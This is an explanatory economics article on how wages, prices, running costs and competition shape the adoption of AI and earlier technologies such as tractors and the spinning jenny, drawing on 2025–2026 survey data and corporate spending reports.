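# Do economic incentives constrain the adoption of transformative AI and institutional change?

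## What it means for incentives to constrain a technology

An invention can work for years before many people use it. Whether people adopt it depends partly on *incentives*, the gains and losses they expect from each choice. A deposit on glass bottles, for example, is an incentive to return them. Wages, prices, taxes, fines, rivals' behaviour and the effort of learning something new also influence choices. Economists use these forces to explain why some technologies spread in a few years while others took generations, but they disagree about how the same forces will affect artificial intelligence. Some expect cost, habit and the difficulty of coordinating to keep slowing its adoption long after it can do most kinds of work. Others expect competition to overcome those obstacles, perhaps faster than anyone would like.

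### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky. Forecasters often quantify it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Going from 2% growth a year to 20%, for example, would cut the time an economy takes to double from 35 years to under four. AI that did most of a country's accounting, law and engineering, and left the people trained for that work to find another living, might qualify, while a chatbot that drafts an accountant's letters falls far short. Because the definition concerns effects, an unused system cannot meet it, however capable it is.

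An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, formal or customary, that shapes how people deal with one another. Examples include the queue at a bus stop, the law that only licensed pharmacists may dispense certain medicines, and the firm, with its accepted chain of command. Institutions create many of the incentives people face, and a new technology may lead people to replace those institutions.

A *relative price* is the cost of one way of doing a job compared with another, such as a self-checkout machine compared with a cashier. The machine's relative price falls if the machine gets cheaper or if cashiers' wages rise. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people other than the one who makes it, such as the sleep neighbours lose when someone practises the drums at midnight. A *coordination failure* is a stable outcome that is worse for everyone than another stable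 outcome they could reach if they all changed course together. For example, friends who all dislike their messaging app may stay on it for years because anyone who leaves alone has nobody to talk to.

### Four effects and a test

"Constraint" can mean several things, as self-checkout in grocery shops shows. Incentives can *stop* adoption, as in a corner shop where the machine would never pay for itself because the one clerk also stocks the shelves and no wages would be saved. They can *slow* it, as when a chain waits for its old tills to wear out. They can also *redirect* it, as when a chain that loses money to theft installs the machines but keeps an attendant to watch them, instead of running the unstaffed shop the engineers had in mind.

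Incentives can also *push* a change faster than the people involved would jointly choose. Suppose two chains would both rather keep their staffed tills, but either could win customers by cutting its costs first. Both install machines, and neither gains on the other. An agreement to keep the staffed tills would need enforcement, because each chain would do better by installing machines while the other held back. Since keeping the staffed tills is not a stable outcome, this is not a coordination failure in the strict sense.

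Adoption can be both too slow and too fast, because this section measures the two against different dates. Delay is the time since the technology could first do the job, while adoption is too fast if it comes before the date that those affected would have chosen together. Suppose a technology could have spread in 2026 and spreads in 2030, but would have waited until 2033 if everyone affected had had a say. It is four years late by the first measure and three years early by the second, so evidence of delay does not refute people who fear a race.

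Let *k* be what a technology can do and *p* the payoffs a user faces, including wages, prices, penalties and what rivals do. The user adopts the technology at a date *T*(*k*, *p*) and in a form *F*(*k*, *p*). Incentives matter if a realistic change in payoffs from *p* to *p′* would alter *T* or *F* while *k* stayed the same. The change must be realistic because a large enough subsidy would get almost any technology adopted.

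Some delays fail the test. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however much the sponsor would pay to have it sooner. If nobody in a firm has heard of a tool, the constraint is a lack of knowledge, although a larger payoff would give someone a reason to look. Holding capability fixed is a simplification, since research funding also responds to payoffs.

### How far business use lags

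AI capability has run well ahead of business use. In December 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, as Sarma and colleagues note. Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in February. Over the same winter, fewer than one in five American businesses reported using AI for anything.

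That figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau sends every two weeks to about 200,000 firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts use at 18% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by the number of people each firm employs, the figure is 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, the unweighted rate stayed between 17% and 20% up to early May 2026.

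The share of American businesses using AI has risen since, with no sign of a sudden rush. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running copy of the official figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November. The share rose about seven percentage points from mid-November 2025 to early October 2026. At that pace it would reach half late in 2029, though new technologies seldom spread at a constant rate. Firms predicted their own adoption fairly well. Over the winter they expected 22% to be using AI within six months, and the figure for early July was 21.5%.

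Adoption varies widely around the average. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that about 14% of retailers used AI in the spring, compared with nearly 40% of businesses in the information sector. Among very large information, finance and professional firms, the rate had already reached 50% to 60% over the winter. All of these businesses can buy much the same models, so the difference must come from what the models are worth to each business, what it costs to put them to work, or what its managers know about them. The test counts the first two as payoffs but not the third, and adoption rates alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to payoffs and how much to lack of knowledge.

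### Why the surveys disagree

Other estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78% (collected in Goldschlag 2026, *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*).

Survey wording accounts for some of this. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. When the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", the reported rate rose from 10% to 17%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), breaks the increase down by industry. The rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, as one would expect if manufacturers use AI mostly in the office rather than on the factory floor.

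Figures from before and after the wording change do not form one series. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management charted an apparent decline in AI use among firms with 250 or more employees, to about 12%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew the chart with a gap at the change. His six-survey average for the same group was about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. The increase from 12% to 30% combines the effect of the new wording with growth in use, while the wording stayed the same during the later rise to 40.7%.

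The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. The adoption rate barely moved. The share of businesses that do not know whether they use the technology is 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), up from 10% or 11% at the end of 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

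The 78% comes from a November 2025 survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked 1,032 executives about their firms and weighted the answers by employment. Allen thinks the gap with the Census is probably due mainly to the mix of firms and the unit counted. The Census Bureau's own weighted figure casts some doubt on this, because weighting raises its rate from 18% to 32%, which leaves 46 of the 60 percentage points between the surveys unexplained. The Atlanta survey covered a broad list of technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, but its figure for text generation by large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) was still 54%.

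Much of the rest is probably due to who answers and what they think counts as AI use. An executive may know more about the firm than whoever fills in the government form. Allen points out that an executive may also feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Census respondents may assume that the Bureau wants only substantial use reported.

Surveys of workers also count people who use a chatbot whether or not their firm has a policy on it. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 40.5% of employed Americans used generative AI (which produces text, images or other media on request) for work in August 2026. Comparing this figure with the Census data suggests that firms are unaware of much of their staff's AI use. The firms that told the Bureau their workers use AI in their tasks account for 41% of employment, so if no one used it at other firms, nearly everyone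 in those firms would have to be a user. Yet Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in most of the occupations and tasks where workers use generative AI, fewer than half of them do. The two surveys do not cover exactly the same people, and some workers may overstate their use, but the mismatch is large.

The worker figures are not steady either. The same tracker stood at 45.2% in May, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), and fell almost five points by August, while the Census rate rose. One survey wave is not enough to show whether use really dropped. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in October that Gallup and its partners found only 28% of employees using AI at least once a week. Payment records offer a check on what people say. Ramp, a company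 that manages business expenses, finds that 48% of its customers paid for AI in February 2026, but firms that choose such a service are not typical.

| Who is counted | What counts as use | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses, equally weighted | Any business function, past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses, weighted by employment | Any business function, past two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
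| US employees | AI at least weekly | Reported October 2026 | 28% | Chalfant |
| US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job | August 2026 | 40.5% | Harvard University |
| Ramp's business customers | Paid AI subscription | February 2026 | 48% | Goldschlag |
| US firms, through executives, weighted by employment | Any of seven AI technologies | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

The sources differ much less on how deeply AI is used. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI in August 2026, and it saved them an estimated 2.1% of those hours. Executives give the highest adoption figures, but nine in ten saw no impact from AI on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and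 colleagues, 2026). The paper surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

### Two explanations of the gap

On one view, incentives and bottlenecks normally make the adoption of a powerful technology gradual, and more intelligence does little to remove them. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise the economist Benjamin Jones's argument that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would still limit the speed of innovation. Growth models in which tasks that resist automation hold down total output support the same conclusion. Agrawal and colleagues add that managers have designed most workflows to run without hard problems coming up, so a sudden supply of brilliant problem-solvers has little to do until someone redesigns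 the work. History offers some support, since American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors. However, the bottlenecks differ in how far people can loosen them. Paying more can't make cells grow much faster in a dish, but a firm will reorganise sooner if the reward is larger, and a legislature can speed up an approval.

The rival view is that competition makes adoption fast and hard to refuse. A firm whose competitor cuts costs with AI must match it or lose customers, and it has little reason to consider how its layoffs reduce spending at other firms. New entrants add to the pressure, because an established company's talent no longer protects it if any start-up can rent expert-level intelligence. Adoption may also be faster than it was for earlier technologies. Sarma and colleagues point out that software reaches users almost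 at once through the cloud, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and that capable systems might help with their own deployment. By Harvard University's count, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Most American businesses can evidently still do without it, but the argument concerns what happens once a rival's savings are large enough to lower its prices. With nine in ten executives reporting no effect on productivity, few firms can have had to choose between matching such a rival and losing customers.

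## When replacing labour with machines pays

A firm under no pressure from rivals still gains by using a machine that does the same job for less. Suppose a worker finishes *a* units of work an hour for a wage of *w*, and a machine finishes *b* units an hour at an hourly cost of *r*, which includes its purchase price, power and repairs. Each unit then costs *w*/*a* by hand and *r*/*b* by machine. The machine pays when *r*/*b* ≤ *w*/*a*, which is the same as

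*b*/*r* ≥ *a*/*w*.

Replacing a worker with a machine pays only if a dollar spent on the machine buys at least as much work as a dollar spent on the worker. A machine half as fast as a person is worth having if it costs a tenth as much. A user's *adoption threshold* is the point at which a machine becomes cheaper for that user than what it replaces, all costs included. The same machine at the same price can be worth buying for one firm but not another, because the first pays higher wages or has more work over which to spread the cost.

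### A worked example

With AI, a firm must also account for failures and the time spent checking the output. Suppose one run of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) costs $40, succeeds 80% of the time and needs 15 minutes of review. A person would take an hour and a half to do the same task, and does it from scratch whenever the AI fails.

| Expected cost per task | At $80 an hour | At $30 an hour |
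|---|---|---|
| AI run | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Review (15 minutes) | $20.00 | $7.50 |
| Redoing failures (20% of 1.5 hours) | $24.00 | $9.00 |
| Total with AI | $84.00 | $56.50 |
| Person alone | $120.00 | $45.00 |

The firm that pays $80 an hour adopts the agent and the firm that pays $30 does not, although the agent is equally capable in both. To find the wage at which the two methods cost the same, let *c* be the cost of a run, *s* the success rate, *v* the hours of review and *h* the hours a person needs. AI pays when *c* + *vw* + (1 − *s*)*hw* ≤ *hw*, which simplifies to

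*c* ≤ (*sh* − *v*)*w*.

In this example, the term in brackets equals 0.95 hours, so the agent saves money only if the hourly wage is above about $42. Halving the price of a run would lower that threshold to $21. Making the agent perfectly reliable would lower it only to $32, so the firm that pays $30 would still not save money by using it.

If review took 72 minutes, it would use up all the time the agent saves on average, and the firm would gain nothing even from a free agent. Running the agent again after each failure, instead of handing the job to a person, cuts the expected cost at $80 an hour from $84 to $75, but the threshold stays at $42, provided each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

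The example leaves out mistakes that the reviewer misses, which could cost far more than the run. It also leaves out the cost of setting up the system. A set-up cost of $50,000 adds $50 to each task over a thousand tasks, which is more than the $36 saving at the higher wage. Over ten thousand tasks, it adds $5 to each.

### Why American farmers kept their horses

The American farm tractor is a well-known case of slow adoption. Tractors were on sale by 1910, yet in 1920 farms still had more than 26 million horses and mules, and about 3 million remained in 1960. Several economists calculated which farms were large enough for a tractor to pay and concluded that farmers in the 1920s and early 1930s had been too slow to buy. They blamed *frictions*, which are obstacles, such as scarce credit, that keep people from making the cheapest choice.

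Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, asked whether prices alone could account for the delay. In their model, farmers rent tractors, horses and land and hire workers each year, in whatever mix earns the most profit. They don't have to save up for a tractor or learn to drive one. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated how readily farmers switched between tractors and horses, then used actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960 to calculate how many tractors farmers in the model would use.

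Better tractors and rising farm wages help explain why tractors spread fastest in the 1940s and 1950s. Price alone cannot explain the timing, because tractor prices fell sharply between 1910 and 1920 and were about the same in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s. By Manuelli and Seshadri's index, the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors for the same work, so low wages kept horses competitive in the 1930s and rising wages made them expensive to use in the 1940s.

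With these figures, the model closely follows the real spread of the tractor. Manuelli and Seshadri then held one input at a time at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, the model gives about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, it gives far too few, especially after 1940. Fixing the price of horses makes hardly any difference, because buying the animals was a small part of the cost of farming with them. Earlier research had emphasised horse prices as a cause of the delay.

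Incentives therefore explain only part of the delay, because wages are part of the payoffs *p* but tractor quality is part of the capability *k*. A farmer who turned down a tractor in 1920 was refusing a cruder machine than the one his son bought in 1950.

The close fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the numbers of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity each year to match recorded total output. The path between those two dates, farm employment and land prices provide a stronger test, and the model tracks them fairly well. It does worse with horses, whose numbers fall too quickly after 1940. This error would be expected if farmers kept horses they already owned, since the model leaves out that behaviour.

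The model also takes wages and tractor quality as given, so it cannot explain why tractors improved so gradually. What farmers were willing to pay may have influenced what manufacturers designed. A good fit for the whole country doesn't rule out frictions on particular farms, where a bank's refusal to lend could have stopped a profitable purchase. Still, the study shows that a fifty-year delay is not in itself evidence that anything obstructed adoption, because horses may have been cheaper for many farmers over much of that time.

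### The price of accuracy

In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues produced the first estimates of this kind for AI, covering computer vision, software that interprets images. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary by members of the team, gives the example of a small bakery where checking food quality takes up about 6% of a baker's work. With five bakers each earning $48,000 a year, a vision system could save about $14,000 a year at most, far less than such a system costs. It might be worthwhile for a large industrial bakery.

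One study identified 414 visual tasks that computer vision might take over. Automation would have saved money on tasks that accounted for 23% of the pay for this work. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably have automated less than a tenth of its visual work, because it alone would have had to pay to customise each system. If suppliers had sold shared systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the figure could have reached 88%.

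That study compared a worker with a system of equal accuracy. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let firms choose how accurate a system to buy. Let *W* be the cost of a task when people do all of it, *δ* the share of the task that AI could technically do, and *r*(*a*) the fraction of that share that a system of accuracy *a* takes over. If the system costs *κ*(*a*), the firm's total cost is

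*W*[1 − *δr*(*a*)] + *κ*(*a*).

A more accurate system saves more labour but costs more. The cost is *convex*, meaning that each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, because extra data, training and model size bring diminishing returns. A firm should keep improving the system until the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves. If the firm reaches that point before the system is as accurate as a worker, partial automation is cheapest. In radiology, for instance, software might separate normal scans from abnormal ones while a doctor makes the diagnosis.

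Li and colleagues estimated the cost curve by adapting an image-recognition model to new tasks under 80 conditions. They estimate that a small system replaces 80% of the labour in a task with two possible answers. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large raises this only to 91%. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same expansion raises the share from 35% to 75%. Most of the simple task is therefore cheap to automate, but the rest is expensive, while the complex task needs a large investment before AI replaces most of the labour.

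They then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the American economy, using a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the jobs to learn how accurate workers are. If each firm needs its own system, automation is worthwhile for work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for all the work computer vision could do. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

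If all the firms in an industry group use one system for the same task, the share worth automating rises to 96.7%. With one system for the whole economy, it rises to 99.6%, and nearly all of that (95.8%) is full automation. The share rises because more users split the cost, which makes even the last and most expensive gains in accuracy worth paying for.

This weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support that conclusion for firms that build their own systems, but not for work that firms can hand to a shared system. They regard the economy-wide case as an upper bound, and real tasks are less uniform than it assumes. For example, a system that inspects welds in one factory may need retraining for the lighting in another.

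The model also holds wages, computing prices and the list of tasks fixed, and it leaves out any benefit from work of better than human quality. The two studies' firm-level estimates, 23% and 10.8%, differ, probably because they depend heavily on the researchers' cost assumptions and on which parts of a job they count. Even with full sharing, the work that computer vision could profitably take over accounts for less than 4% of all American pay.

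### How far this carries over to general-purpose models

A large language model is more like the shared system than the bakery's, because its developer pays for the training and millions of people use the result. A firm can try one for the price of a subscription. Yet only a quarter of American businesses report using AI at all, which suggests that training costs are not the main obstacle to adoption.

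Each firm still has to pay to connect the model to its records, check the model's work and often reorganise the job around it. Many office tasks also lack the clear right answers that image sorting has, so it is harder to know how much checking is enough.

Users also pay for part of a general-purpose model's accuracy each time they run it, by choosing a larger model or letting it work for longer. Sharing the model among many users does not spread this cost, because each user pays it on every task. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested AI agents on AI research tasks in June and July. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score for the best of three attempts, 0.790, at an average cost of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, so Opus 4.7 cost more than five times as much for an extra 0.018 points. A higher price does not always buy a better result, since GLM-5.2 cost $33.00, twice as much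 as GPT-5.5, and scored only 0.757.

The cost of automation is thus still convex with general-purpose models, but part of the convexity shifts from building a system to running it. Partial automation may last longest where mistakes are expensive and each small gain in reliability adds a lot to the cost of every use. For routine work that a cheap model does well enough, the results for shared systems are probably a better guide.

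### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

AI suppliers usually charge by the *token*, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. The price per token for the same level of performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. But the newest models are not always cheaper. Claude Fable 5 launched in 2026 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, which TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* describes as a doubling.

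Whether adoption pays depends on the cost of a finished task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), an agent working on a coding task used on average 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. If the price per token falls to a tenth while a job takes 1,200 times as many tokens, the bill rises 120-fold. The agent also does far more work, since it may fix a fault that a chatbot would only discuss.

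Total spending can rise for the same reason. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that the consultancy Bain found the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while companies' consumption grew by 450%. These figures imply that spending nearly tripled. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

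The least a user must spend to reach a given standard is a better measure than the price per token. It is one of several measures that METR (2026) sets out in a note on comparing models. It is undefined for a model that cannot reach the standard however much the user spends. Once a cheap model can reach the standard, the price of the best model no longer matters for that task.

The cost of a task varies widely between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which used list prices from October, reports that a data-analysis task cost an average of $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with the Chinese model GLM. In the worked example, replacing the $40 run with one at $8.46 would lower the threshold from $42 an hour to about $9. At 5.5 cents, nearly all of the expense would come from review and failures. At $89.90, the cost of a research task with Opus 4.7, the threshold would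 be about $95. These comparisons assume that all the models have the same success rate and need the same human working time, which would not be true of any real set of models.

It is less clear whether agents are becoming cheaper relative to people as they take on longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord took METR's data on software tasks and divided the AI's cost by the time a person would need. At their cheapest, agents cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for an engineer. Some cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit. Ord concludes that practical use may fall further behind what the best agents can do.

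Ord's evidence is weaker for the trend than for the spread. He cautions that METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, which may make them look several times more expensive than they are. His method also uses the spending limit at which an agent nears its best performance. That limit has to cover the longest tasks the agent can solve, so it overstates the cost of a typical one. A higher cost for a longer task also doesn't indicate inefficiency. Epoch AI points out in a reply to Ord that harder tasks often inherently need more steps, and that a person would charge more for them too.

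### The budget overruns of 2026

Early in 2026 several large companies urged their staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Uber ranked teams by their use of AI tools and spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, said the connection between this use and better products "is not there yet", according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool.

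A company that overruns its budget has spent more than it planned, but the work may still have been worth the money. Willison finds Uber's overrun unsurprising because the company would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. Uber's engineers also had a reason to use tokens whether or not the tokens were useful, because the engineers didn't pay for them and a leaderboard rewarded heavier use.

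Some of the most striking comparisons with wages are also weak evidence about replacing workers. In Axios's *AI can cost more than human workers now*, an Nvidia vice president said that his team's computing costs far exceeded its pay. But his team researches deep learning, and that research itself needs computing power, in addition to any used as a substitute for labour.

Typical spending is much lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 companies and concluded that the press had greatly exaggerated the problem, according to 龙's Chinese-language report *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*. Among Ramp's business customers, the top 1% spend about $90,000 a year on AI per employee, the top 10% about $7,300 and the median customer $136. Most of the companies SemiAnalysis spoke to had still set firm spending limits. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month per person, while the payments company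 Stripe allowed about $2,000.

In the spring, Gergely collected accounts from 15 companies for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. About half were letting AI spending rise while they tried to measure the results, and others were curbing it. One founder compared $24,000 a year in AI costs per engineer with cash pay of $200,000 to $400,000. On those figures, AI would pay for itself if it made an engineer 6% to 12% more productive. A games studio, by contrast, considered $200 a month per developer too expensive.

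The companies that cut back mostly looked for cheaper ways to use AI rather than giving it up. One reduced its costs by 30% by changing the default model in its tools. An online retailer instead banned cheaper models for coding, because one small error in live software could create hours of work. Both choices make sense under the adoption condition, because a cheap model lowers the cost of a run but can raise the total cost if failures are expensive.

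By August, according to technology chief Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced tools while lowering the cost per token, partly by reusing text that the models had already processed. Rogelberg notes that Naga did not say whether total computing use had risen or fallen. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56% by sending them to cheaper models.

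In October Apple lowered the daily AI spending limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 and was considering $100 for some teams, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Even so, an engineer who spent $200 every working day would use close to $50,000 worth of AI a year. At companies like these, running costs now influence which model people use and for what, but they have not stopped adoption.

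Firms still know little about what they gain from their spending on AI. 赵 reports in *企业AI账单失控* that Bain found some firms had used AI to cut costs by 10% to 20%, but that many had increased their spending before such savings arrived. A company that cannot measure the benefit cannot tell whether it has reached the point where replacing labour pays. It may spend too much out of fear of falling behind, or too little because the cost is easier to see than the benefit.

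### Whether today's prices will last

All these calculations take the price of AI as given, but suppliers may be unable to sustain it. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, argues that suppliers subsidise tokens to attract customers and that today's prices could be the lowest ever.

Whether AI is sold below cost depends on which prices and costs are compared. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving a model costs about a quarter of the list price, according to the software company Arize. On that estimate, customers who pay by the token more than cover the cost of running the model. But Arize calculates that a subscriber who uses a $200 flat-rate plan to its limit consumes about $3,500 worth of computing, though lighter users make up some of the difference. Firms that judge the cost of AI by flat-rate plans may therefore underestimate what heavy use will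 cost once they pay by the token.

A supplier must also pay for research, for training the next model and for computing capacity that it reserves years ahead. Blake reports projections that OpenAI will spend $14.1 billion on running its models in 2026, excluding those other expenses. A price that covers running costs may still be too low to keep a supplier in business.

Suppliers that cannot cover these costs from revenue need outside money, and the return that lenders and investors demand, the *cost of capital*, becomes part of the price of AI. 赵 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in 2026 to go public at valuations close to $1 trillion. Investors would pay that much only if they expected large profits later, which could come from more customers, cheaper computing or higher prices.

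If investors became more cautious, the effect on adoption would depend on how far each user was from the threshold. In the worked example, the firm that pays $80 an hour would keep using the agent until the price of a run rose from $40 to $76, while a firm that pays $45 would stop at about $43. Higher financing costs would slow the construction of new data centres, but existing ones would still be worth running at any price above their operating costs. A financial crisis could therefore leave AI cheap for a while but delay the capacity needed for much wider use.

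## How prices steer what gets invented

Manuelli and Seshadri took improvements in tractors as given, but engineers choose what to work on, and they usually choose things people will pay for. *Directed technical change* is the theory that prices and market size influence which technologies people invent as well as which they use.

### From Hicks to Acemoglu

The British economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when labour becomes more expensive relative to capital, inventors look for ways to use less labour. W. E. G. Salter objected in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that a firm wants to lower its total costs, so a dollar saved on machinery is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. Expensive labour is a reason to buy an existing machine, but it isn't obviously a reason to look for labour-saving inventions over other kinds.

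The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, answered by working out what inventors themselves would earn. Suppose an economy has *H* skilled and *L* unskilled workers, and each group uses its own kind of machine. An inventor can design a machine for either group and then has a monopoly on selling it. Let *V*<sub>H</sub> and *V*<sub>L</sub> be the value of the future profits from each kind of machine, and *p*<sub>H</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> the prices of the goods the two groups make. In the version that Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, teaches to graduate students, steady growth implies

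*V*<sub>H</sub>/*V*<sub>L</sub> = (*p*<sub>H</sub>/*p*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>1/*β*</sup> × (*H*/*L*),

where *β* is a constant between 0 and 1. The price term is the *price effect*: a machine is worth more if it helps to make an expensive good, which favours machines for scarce workers. The ratio *H*/*L* is the *market-size effect*: a machine with more users sells more copies, which favours machines for abundant workers.

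These effects pull against each other, because a larger skilled workforce makes more goods and so lowers their price. The outcome depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, which is roughly the percentage by which employers change the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers when their relative wage changes by 1%. If *σ* is above 1, employers swap one group for the other easily, the price falls only a little, and market size wins. If *σ* is below 1, the price falls so far that inventors turn to the scarcer group. They keep shifting their effort until both kinds of research pay equally well. At that point the stock of technology for skilled workers, relative to the stock for unskilled workers, is proportional to

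(*H*/*L*)<sup>*σ* − 1</sup>.

The table shows the results of Acemoglu's equations for an economy where the number of skilled workers doubles and the number of unskilled workers doesn't change. Each entry is a multiple of the starting value.

| *σ* | Skilled workers' relative technology, long run | Their relative wage before technology adjusts | Their relative wage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
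| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.79 | 2.00 |

In every row, the new technology raises the relative wage of the group that grew. This happens even when *σ* is 0.5 and inventors have moved towards machines for unskilled workers. Employers can then hardly replace one group with the other, so making unskilled workers more productive increases the demand for skilled ones, much as faster bricklayers create more work for architects. If *σ* is above 2, the technology raises the growing group's relative wage so much that it ends up higher than it started. Acemoglu notes that most estimates of *σ* for skilled and unskilled workers lie between 1.4 and 2.

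Cotton illustrates the market-size effect. The American Civil War cut off much of British mills' American cotton, so they turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to prepare for spinning. W. Walker Hanlon, whose study Acemoglu summarises, found a burst of spinning patents that seem to have been for Indian cotton, whereas a simple reading of Hicks would predict inventions that made the scarce American cotton go further. The price of Indian cotton then rose relative to American cotton, although Indian cotton had become relatively abundant.

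### The spinning jenny

James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny in Lancashire in the 1760s to spin many threads at once from a single wheel. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007), the economic historian Robert Allen used the jenny to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. A jenny with 24 spindles cost about seventy times as much as a spinning wheel, and one woman could operate either. English wages in the eighteenth century were up to two and a half times as high as French wages, relative to the cost of capital.

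Allen calculated the annual return *r* for a woman who bought a jenny to use at home, by solving

*J* = Σ (*w*Δ*L* − *m*)/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, for *t* = 1 to 10.

Here *J* is the price of the jenny, *w* the daily wage, Δ*L* the days of work the jenny saves each year and *m* the yearly cost of upkeep. Allen assumed that a jenny lasted ten years. In his central case, the woman spins for the equivalent of 100 full days a year and the jenny triples her output per hour, so spinning the same amount takes her about 67 fewer days.

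| Allen's central case | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Full day's wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Value of labour saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Yearly upkeep | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net gain each year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Annual return | 38% | 2.5% |

The spinning jenny cost 134 days' wages in England and 311 in France. Other investments returned about 15%, so the jenny was a good purchase in England but a poor one in France. Across the nine combinations of assumptions Allen tried, the English return ranged from 12% to 59%, while the French return reached 15% only once. For India he calculated a return of −5.2%, but he had to infer both the price of a jenny there and what a woman would have earned.

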